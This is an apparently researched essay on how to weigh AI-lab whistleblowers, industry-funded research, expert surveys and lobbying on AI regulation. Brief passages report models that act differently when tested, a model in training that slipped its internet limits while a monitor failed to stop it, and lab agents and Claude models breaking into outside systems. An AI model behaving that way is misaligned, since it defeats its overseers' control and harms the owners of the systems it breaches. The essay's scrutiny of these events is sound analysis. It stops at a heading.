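His conclusion goes further than his evidence. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had seen models routinely recognise when someone was testing them, which matters because such a model may behave better in the test than in use. He had also heard people speak of their fears far more openly in private than in public, according to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, a Russian-language summary of his resignation post. His admission about Anthropic is quite credible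 because it weakens his own case. However, he spent his career on pretraining, including only four months at Anthropic, so he would have had a limited view of how it decides on releases.

The size of a warning's audience is a bad guide to how much its author knows. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Leike was in a much better position to know than Coxon. He had co-led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, and he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Part of that complaint could be checked. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and reporters later found that the team never got it.

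David Robinson saw releases more closely than Coxon did. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic that October, he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He praised his former colleagues' intentions but wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

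One of Robinson's examples comes from OpenAI's reports. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tightened its controls. A model in training then got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as it was designed to. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, also reports that Robinson never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. Such people may have worked there, but it is telling that someone who handled 12 launches never met one.

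Robinson's largest claim is his forecast that failures will grow with the models' abilities until one of them is beyond repair. He thinks companies should therefore adopt the layered backups and slow planning of a nuclear plant before they build much stronger systems. His job gave him less special insight into this forecast, and the journalist Josh Marshall notes in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Marshall nonetheless finds him unusually credible, because Robinson joined in 2023 sceptical of both AI triumphalism and predictions of doom, and came to think he couldn't rule out the catastrophic risks. The company can't have hired him for a belief he didn't yet hold, but he may have absorbed some of his colleagues' assumptions, as Marshall also suspects.

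OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives this some support, reporting that the company had just shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests. Shelving a major launch is expensive, and it is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. The shelved launch doesn't address the example of the model that got onto the internet, because that model was still in training and no release decision would have contained it.

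Many readers were more interested in Robinson's money. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted a rule that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience must disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This would be useful to know, because a warning from somebody who still holds shares goes against their own financial interest. Somebody who has sold them all risks less by speaking, so their warning is a weaker sign of conviction, but the sale gives them no motive to invent it. Another reader objected that people without money don't dare to speak at all. If so, the public mostly hears from long-serving staff with vested shares, and we can infer little from a junior colleague's silence.

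### Zarkesh's argument that altruism can drive a race

Coxon worried about what competition would do to Anthropic, while Shaya Zarkesh thinks the company's good intentions are part of the problem. He joined in October 2024, later led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left about three months before he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) at the end of November. After almost two years there, some of his shares had probably vested. If he still owns them, he criticised the company against his own financial interest, just after it listed on the stock market.

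His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be safer if people who understood the dangers of AGI, and would make sacrifices to avoid them, were the ones building it.
2. Anyone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead.
3. Decisions that might cost it the lead therefore have to meet a very high standard, while compromises on safety that protect the lead become easier to justify.
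4. The whole case depends on the rivals being worse. The company gains a reason to think badly of them, since a kinder view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend.
5. The same pressure acts on individuals. Employees who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work does harm, and they can avoid the thought by distrusting the competition.

Zarkesh includes himself in the last step. He didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning, he writes, until he had left.

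We can work through steps 2 to 4 with invented numbers. Suppose a company cares only about minimizing total risk, not about money. It has a 50% chance of being first to build the most powerful AI, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Skipping some tests would raise its chance of being first to 80%, but also raise its chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first to 15%.

| Chance that the rival causes a catastrophe if it wins | Total risk with all tests | Total risk after skipping some |
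|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 18% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 15% |

A company acting for the good of humanity will skip the tests if it puts its rival's risk above about 23%, so it would skip them at an estimate of 30% but not at 15%. Nobody can measure a rival's risk precisely enough to be sure whether it is above that threshold. Suppose both companies are equally careful but each believes the other's risk is 30%. Both skip the tests, neither gains an advantage, and the risk rises from 10% to 15%. Distrust, like greed, raises what the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues calls enmity.

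A company's decision to race on an estimate of 30% is distorted if the company would have settled on a lower figure had it not needed the higher one to justify its work. If the estimate is honest, the decision is not distorted, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Anthropic has some reasons to distrust OpenAI that are unrelated to its current interests. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, says that Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly.

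A fairer check is whether Anthropic's opinion of a rival improves when the rival makes a sacrifice for safety. Zarkesh points out that OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and are among the industry's most closely guarded figures, with no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Amodei gave this one sentence in an essay about slowing AI development, which Zarkesh found dismissive. But one short sentence is weak evidence of prejudice. Zarkesh also concedes that OpenAI may favour a measure of progress that suits its competitive position, which would be a good reason for Anthropic to respond without enthusiasm.

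Coxon offers some better support. He told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped justify pushing ahead. Coxon and Zarkesh did different jobs and reported the same attitude, although Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's remarks were public and may have had them in mind.

Zarkesh cites Anthropic's history as evidence that safety gives way. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it decided to stop offering businesses an option under which it keeps no record of their requests, then reversed that decision. All these changes helped Anthropic compete. But the company's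 circumstances also changed, and a plan to stay behind the frontier makes less sense once several rivals have reached it.

He concedes that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run, moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and given external evaluators a place inside the company. These concessions weaken the strongest version of step 3, because delaying pretraining directly risks the company's lead, and the decision was still approved. Other companies were also calling for a slower pace at the time, which made these decisions less dangerous to Anthropic's position than they would have been a year earlier. The argument still holds as a claim that such decisions are hard to get approved.

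### Whether a place at the frontier buys influence

Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic is making the race worse by calling its strategy a "race to the top", in which the safety advances of leading developers eventually spread to the others. Zarkesh accepts that a competitive position is valuable for this strategy, and credits the company with setting precedents on safety and transparency and helping politicians write rules.

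Safety frameworks are a plausible example of such influence. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and many other companies have since done the same. We can't tell how many would have done so anyway. Bad precedents can spread the same way, and OpenAI's escape clause also came after Anthropic's.

Zarkesh replies that influence depends on trust as well as rank. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises his view that Anthropic's example has little influence on companies it has alienated. However, Constantin reports that Altman backed the plan when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, which suggests that OpenAI does listen to Anthropic. Altman's support also fits Zarkesh's belief that OpenAI is more willing to cooperate than his colleagues assumed. If he is right about that, the case for doing whatever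 it takes to stay ahead of OpenAI is weaker.

Neither side has shown how close to the front a company must be. If a company in second or third place would have nearly as much influence over rules, Anthropic could keep most of the benefit and add less to the pressure on everyone else. Zarkesh's conclusion that Anthropic has done more harm than good rests on a similar guess. He argues that it sped up its American rivals by competing with them, and Chinese developers by giving them outputs to train on, but he doesn't estimate by how much. His years at the company make him a good source on its attitudes, but he can't know from that experience how fast OpenAI would have moved without it.

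### Who stays and who speaks

Zarkesh observes that few people leave Anthropic. The selection effect is easier to see at OpenAI, where about 30 people once worked on AGI safety. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained by August 2024, and described the others as "individually giving up". If, for example, 15 of the original 30 had serious doubts about the company and 11 of the 14 who left were doubters, the share of doubters would fall from half to a quarter, and a survey of the remaining staff would look reassuring.

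Not everyone who stays thinks the work is safe. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, the head of Anthropic's alignment work echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution. Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board only weeks before Robinson quoted him, warned of a real risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near future. Both agree with those who left about the danger but think they can do more about it from the inside, a belief that also lets them keep their positions.

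Of the employees who leave, the most alarmed have the strongest reason to write about it, and calmer departures seldom make the news. In calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, a largely favourable account, a former employee admires how quickly the company makes decisions and how it goes "all in" on them. Robinson describes much the same speed and considers it dangerous. When an admirer and a critic agree on a fact like this, readers can be fairly confident of it and can judge for themselves whether it is a fault.

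Leaving can also change a person's views. In his first three months outside, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at rival companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and his doubts about Anthropic hardened. He takes this as a sign that he had been in a bubble. He may be right, but his new contacts had their own interests, and someone who has given up a well-paid job has a motive to believe the decision was right.

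The silence of current staff became harder to interpret in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as its chief futurist in July, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal and that OpenAI hadn't said enough to justify so damaging a step. Dismissing them for leaking trade secrets would be ordinary discipline, but dismissing them for passing on safety concerns would punish the kind of disclosure that outsiders most need. Their former colleagues may not know which happened either, and those with unvested shares have good reason not to risk disclosing safety concerns themselves.

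## Weighing AI research and expert opinion by funding and employer

Outsiders who want to check what a company or a former employee says about AI usually turn to published research and surveys of experts. But AI companies employ many AI researchers, fund others, and own the models and data that the rest want to study.

### A checklist for a single paper

Six checks cover most of what a reader needs to know about a paper's independence.

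| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Authors' employers | Company jobs, including part-time posts and start-ups that a university address may hide |
| Funding | Grants, gifts and fellowships in the acknowledgements, and what the funder sells |
| Past funding | Ties from roughly the last five years, on authors' CVs and companies' lists of award winners |
| Access | Data, computing power or unreleased models that the company could refuse to provide next time |
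| Veto | Whether the company approved the design or could delay or block publication |
| Questions not asked | The result the funder would least like, and whether the study could have found it |

A declaration of no competing interests doesn't rule out industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It used public records to identify authors whom Meta, Google, Microsoft or X had employed, funded or worked with within the journal's disclosure period, which was three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. It found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also identifies a policy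 article whose authors left out several company affiliations.

Public records also miss a lot of company funding. When the team compared them with journal editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Companies that give researchers access often keep a veto over the research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration in which Meta let academics study its platforms during the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experiment, which the project's outside observer called "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers' first papers did not disclose. Reviewers therefore judged the results without knowing that the platform had less harmful content than usual.

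Papers seldom explain what a sponsor was allowed to do. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that only 20 of 95 company-funded trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, described the sponsor's role. If a paper relies on company data but doesn't mention who could stop its publication, the reader should ask the authors.

The last check is the hardest, because nothing in a paper shows which questions the researchers left out. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that studies of medical AI usually measure how accurately a model classifies cases, and seldom measure whether patients live longer or better. Researchers can also ask the right question but use a method that is unlikely to find harm. For instance, an experiment in which people leave social media for a few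 weeks would probably miss damage that takes years to build up or to heal.

Statistical standards also affect which results count as findings. In one study, Meta's researchers counted a benefit to well-being as significant if p was below 0.1, a lenient threshold. In the election project, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so they reported no significant effect. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but 0.076 would have counted as significant under the threshold used for benefits.

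### How common company ties are

Studies of company ties in AI research appear to contradict each other because researchers measured those ties differently. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, used authors' affiliations in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the funders that papers acknowledged. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used the CVs of professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Toronto.

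| Study | Sample | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 NLP papers, 2000–2024 | At least one author with a company affiliation | 28% overall; more than a third in 2024 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences | A company among the paper's acknowledged funders | 0.6% in 1998; 11% in 2020; 9% in 2022 |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 267 computer science professors | A grant or award from a large technology company at any time | 52% of those with known funding |

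Studies differ on which papers and researchers they count as tied to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg would count a paper that a Google employee and a professor wrote together without a grant, but not one that a professor wrote alone with a Google grant. Gnewuch and Ruas would do the reverse. Abdalla and Abdalla count a professor who won a Google award fifteen years ago, whatever the professor works on now.

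The professors' figure is also the least certain. Of the 267, 77 had received company money, 72 had not, and the other 118 couldn't be classified from their CVs, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The paper also reports that 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories had some financial tie to a large technology company, including studentships and past jobs. Another 16 had unknown histories. The known cases probably exaggerate how common ties are, because one internship is enough to establish a tie, while ruling out every tie takes a complete record.

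Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the fall from 11% to 9% after 2020 came from companies moving away from conferences, and note that Meta released its report on the Llama model without publishing it at one. The fall doesn't show that companies were losing interest in research.

Company-funded papers get more attention. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. But the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas interpret this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%. Researchers also cite some company papers because they use the tools introduced in them, such as Meta's PyTorch.

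The paper's title also claims "greater insularity", which is misleading. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. Publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

These figures count only people and payments, so they don't show that company money changed a finding. To detect distortion, researchers have to compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent studies on similar questions.

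### What medicine found

Medical researchers have compared industry-funded studies with other studies many times. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, this is possible because most trials declare their funding and many are similar enough to pool. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of sponsored studies would.

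Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the standard checks for bias, and they more often reported adequate blinding (hiding who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that these checks miss whatever produces the gap between sponsored and other studies. For example, a sponsor can run a trial well but compare its treatment with a weak competitor.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because a company that pays only for trials of its most promising drugs should get more good results. But the review also found that sponsored studies were less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their results, and this wouldn't explain that.

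Some reviews found no link between funding and results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, of which five found a link and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. However, 32 of the 40 company-funded trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) that declared other funding. The ratio of 1.26 is similar to Cochrane's. With only 11 trials in the second group, the study could hardly have distinguished a real difference of that size from chance.

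Mixed funding might reduce the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 highly cited trials with company sponsorship, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so the extra funders may not explain the difference.

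The evidence from medicine is good reason to expect company-funded AI research to favour the funder, but the figure of 1.34 shouldn't be applied to AI. AI safety has no comparable collection of matched studies, and researchers test different models in different ways. The papers are also harder to sort by funding because, as Bosten and Kleinberg note, the main NLP association doesn't require authors at its conferences to declare conflicts of interest.

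Outsiders can often rerun a test on a released AI model within days, while repeating a drug trial can take years. A company's stake in the results is therefore a reason to discount mainly the claims that outsiders can't check, such as those about unreleased models or private user data.

### The comparison with tobacco

A company can also influence research by choosing which questions to pay for. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers in 1954 promising to cooperate with those protecting public health. The industry then set up a research fund, which by 1986 claimed more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this science was good, but the people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and funded research on other possible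 causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla find several parallels between large technology companies and the tobacco industry. Technology companies began funding work on AI ethics as their public image worsened in the late 2010s. Leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company.

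There are good objections to comparing technology companies with tobacco companies. We know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits exposed their files. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such files for technology companies and don't claim that the influence is deliberate. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are much harder to trace than a smoker's death. Academics may also be unable to study technology companies' systems without working with those companies. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites evidence that industry-funded academics publish more and can take on more novel topics.

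Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts cigarette companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, with AI companies, which talk openly about future dangers. On his account, both industries are serving their own interests, so a reader who looks only for tobacco-style denial would miss the AI companies' method.

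The paper uses tobacco as its comparison partly because of the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which is a poor reason to accept the comparison. New Statesman (2021) reported that one conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". But the magazine also described a leaked document from October 2020 in which Google planned to use "academic allies" to resist European competition rules. A single lobbying plan about competition law is weak evidence about AI safety research, though.

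Google has made the same kind of argument about its critics. It questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

### Which safety topics companies publish

If companies steer research away from awkward subjects, they should publish less on them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. It splits credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but the companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias.

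The team also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use. It concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks, which appeared in 4% of their papers. The figure for universities was only 6%, however, and the gap varies a great deal by topic. Dividing the paper's counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
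|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medical uses | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |

Relative to their output, companies published about twice as often as universities on false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as often on misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. This would be consistent with companies studying the harms that cost them money. But universities showed no more interest than companies in persuasion and addiction, so commercial incentives can't fully explain the gap in research on those two topics.

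The counts have limits. A word search picks up any paper that mentions hospitals, but only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety. The counts also exclude system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, where many safety results appear. Outsiders cannot count the studies that companies carried out but did not release.

Companies' priorities can also change quickly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) identified three neglected areas at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI: the risks from AI systems interacting with one another, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal, so at least one of the gaps had begun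 to close.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in social media research, company ties were unusually common in studies of why users share misinformation and unusually rare in studies of how platforms work. The data don't show whether companies changed what researchers chose to study or picked researchers who already preferred to study users. Either way, policymakers would read more about users' mistakes than about the platforms' design.

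### What experts believe, and who employs them

Surveys of expert opinion raise the same problem, because an employer may shape a person's views or hire them for those views. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The sample included both academics and company researchers, so the overall figures can't show whether working for a company makes people more or less worried.

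Comparing the two groups wouldn't settle this either. If company researchers were less worried, they might have changed their minds because of the job or seen reassuring evidence inside the company, or worried people might have avoided the job. Asking the same people before and after they change jobs would be more informative. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a similar study of researchers' publications.

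In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of its staff's and US adults' views on AI progress, though not on its dangers. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how much they expected it to improve.

Readers have good reasons to discount the staff's answers. Staff own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and Anthropic published the survey the month before its stock market listing. People who expected little from AI were also less likely to take a job there, and employees who didn't respond may have been less enthusiastic. But staff work with unreleased models every day and can see how fast those models are improving. The survey alone can't show how much their answers were influenced by their shares rather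 than their knowledge.

Past forecasts can help in weighing expert opinion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

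So the people with the most to gain from rapid progress also gave some of the best forecasts of it. This is possible because a forecast can be wrong in two ways. It can lean consistently in one direction, which is bias, or it can scatter widely around the truth. The typical error combines the two:

typical error = √(bias² + spread²)

Ignoring a forecast because the forecaster has a stake in the outcome can mean ignoring the more accurate one. In an invented example, a chief executive's predictions are six months too early on average, with a spread of four months, while an outsider's are right on average but have a spread of 18 months. The chief executive's typical error is about 7 months and the outsider's is 18. A reader who knows about the bias can add six months to each of the chief executive's dates, which cuts the typical error to four months.

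Todd's result doesn't prove that company leaders have this kind of insight. When progress is fast, anyone who always predicts fast progress will score well. Company leaders also have some control over the outcome, because they decide how much to spend and when to release a model. It would be better evidence if they had correctly predicted which abilities would arrive late.

Other forecasters have sometimes done well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly close. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was about 20 percentage points too low. Results on specific tests a year or less ahead may be easier to forecast than AI progress in general, and the clearest errors were again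 underestimates.

Todd also has a stake. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the hype from chief executives. His scores support his side of that dispute. But readers can check the forecasts against the results, and he admits his own forecasts were too low. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

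Company leaders who have predicted the speed of AI progress well may still judge safety poorly. They get frequent feedback on how capable their models are, but a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may appear to work for years before it fails. Their forecasts of what a model will be able to do next year therefore deserve more weight than their assurances that it will be safe.

### What academics can gain

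Academics seldom have as much money at stake as company leaders, but their careers can benefit from either endorsing or dismissing warnings of catastrophic risk. An academic who dismisses these warnings stays on good terms with company funders and helps ward off rules that could restrict their own experiments. Dismissing them also protects a reputation for good sense in a department where most people think such fears are science fiction. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased hiring software, may worry that alarm about extinction will draw money and attention away from their field.

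Stressing risk can bring grants, press attention and invitations to advise governments, and it can support a request for more data. Three charitable foundations funded the work of Strauss and colleagues, who recommend that companies give outside researchers access to records of how people use AI. Those researchers would benefit, but the recommendation may still be right.

Different audiences respect different views. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one participant suspected "some prejudice" in the AI safety community against traditional academia, on the grounds that much of the good research had come from elsewhere. Academics who want a job at a safety organisation may therefore have reasons to emphasise different things from those who want tenure.

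*Collaboration or Corporate Capture* cites an observation that research on policy tends to favour ties between universities and industry, while philosophers of science are more likely to condemn them. Philosophers rarely need a company's data or computers, so they lose little by condemning such ties. A computer scientist who gives up company funding to stay independent may be unable to run the experiment.

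## Judging arguments for and against regulation when the speakers have a stake

Lawmakers hear only a small part of the research and expert opinion on AI, usually from people with a stake in regulation. Many of these people accuse their opponents of taking positions for money. Some of these accusations are testable, but it helps to know first how arguments reach lawmakers.

### How an argument gets a hearing

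Companies pay lobbyists to make their case to officials. In official disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 to lobby the US federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta reported spending about $24 million in 2024.

Companies also write to officials directly, and some of what they write is slanted. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces.

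Political donations can make it easier to meet senior officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. The experiment measured only access, so it doesn't show that donors changed anyone's position.

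The weight of an expert letter depends on who signs it. Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up. Yoshua Bengio, an academic who was not building such a company, also signed it. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave up little by signing, because the statement asked for no specific action.

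Public attention can sometimes do the work of money, as it did for Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, launched some months later to counter it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

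*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, from official campaign records, that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this (42%) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June, but because the networks spent on both sides of the race, his defeat doesn't show how much the money mattered.

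By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Giving to candidates in safe seats also helps anyone who wants access, because those candidates will almost certainly be in Congress afterwards.

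Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the newsletter Transformer (2026), concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the pro-safety groups did better than the industry's groups.

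### When reformers and profit-seekers want the same rule

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. Capture doesn't require bribery, because a regulator that relies on companies for data and expertise may gradually come to see the problem as they do.

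Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they wanted people to drink less, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked the bans and quietly profited from them, because legal sellers had to stop selling for the day.

The bootleggers' support is a reason to read the details of the ban, though it doesn't make the ban a bad law. Both groups want the shops shut, but only the Baptists want the police to chase illegal sellers. In AI, a reformer and a large company might both support compulsory testing but disagree about who picks the tester. Companies can also want common rules to relieve the pressure on them to cut corners, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

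Showing that a company would gain from a rule is only the start of a case for regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter also asks for evidence that the policy shifted away from a stated account of the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused this shift. Few accusations of capture in the AI debate include evidence of both.

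### "Warnings of catastrophe are marketing"

A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. If the warnings were mainly marketing, people with nothing to sell would seldom repeat them, staff would be less worried in private than in public, and companies would stop issuing them once they drove customers away.

Most of the evidence suggests that warnings about AI's dangers are not marketing for the companies. In October 2026 Bengio told Transformer that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies, advice that is unlikely to promote those companies. Coxon heard colleagues speak more openly about their fears in private. The warnings haven't made the companies popular either. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much people despise data centres and systems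 that "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

The accusation that AI companies' warnings are self-serving is partly right. A company's claim that its next model will be extraordinarily capable helps to sell shares, but a warning that it may be unable to control the model does not. The two often come in the same speech, and a reader can discount the claim and still take the warning seriously. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied to Calvin that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any of Anthropic's costly choices. He has a point, because no evidence could clear a company if its silence and its warnings both counted as proof of greed.

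### "Calls for regulation aim to shut out smaller rivals"

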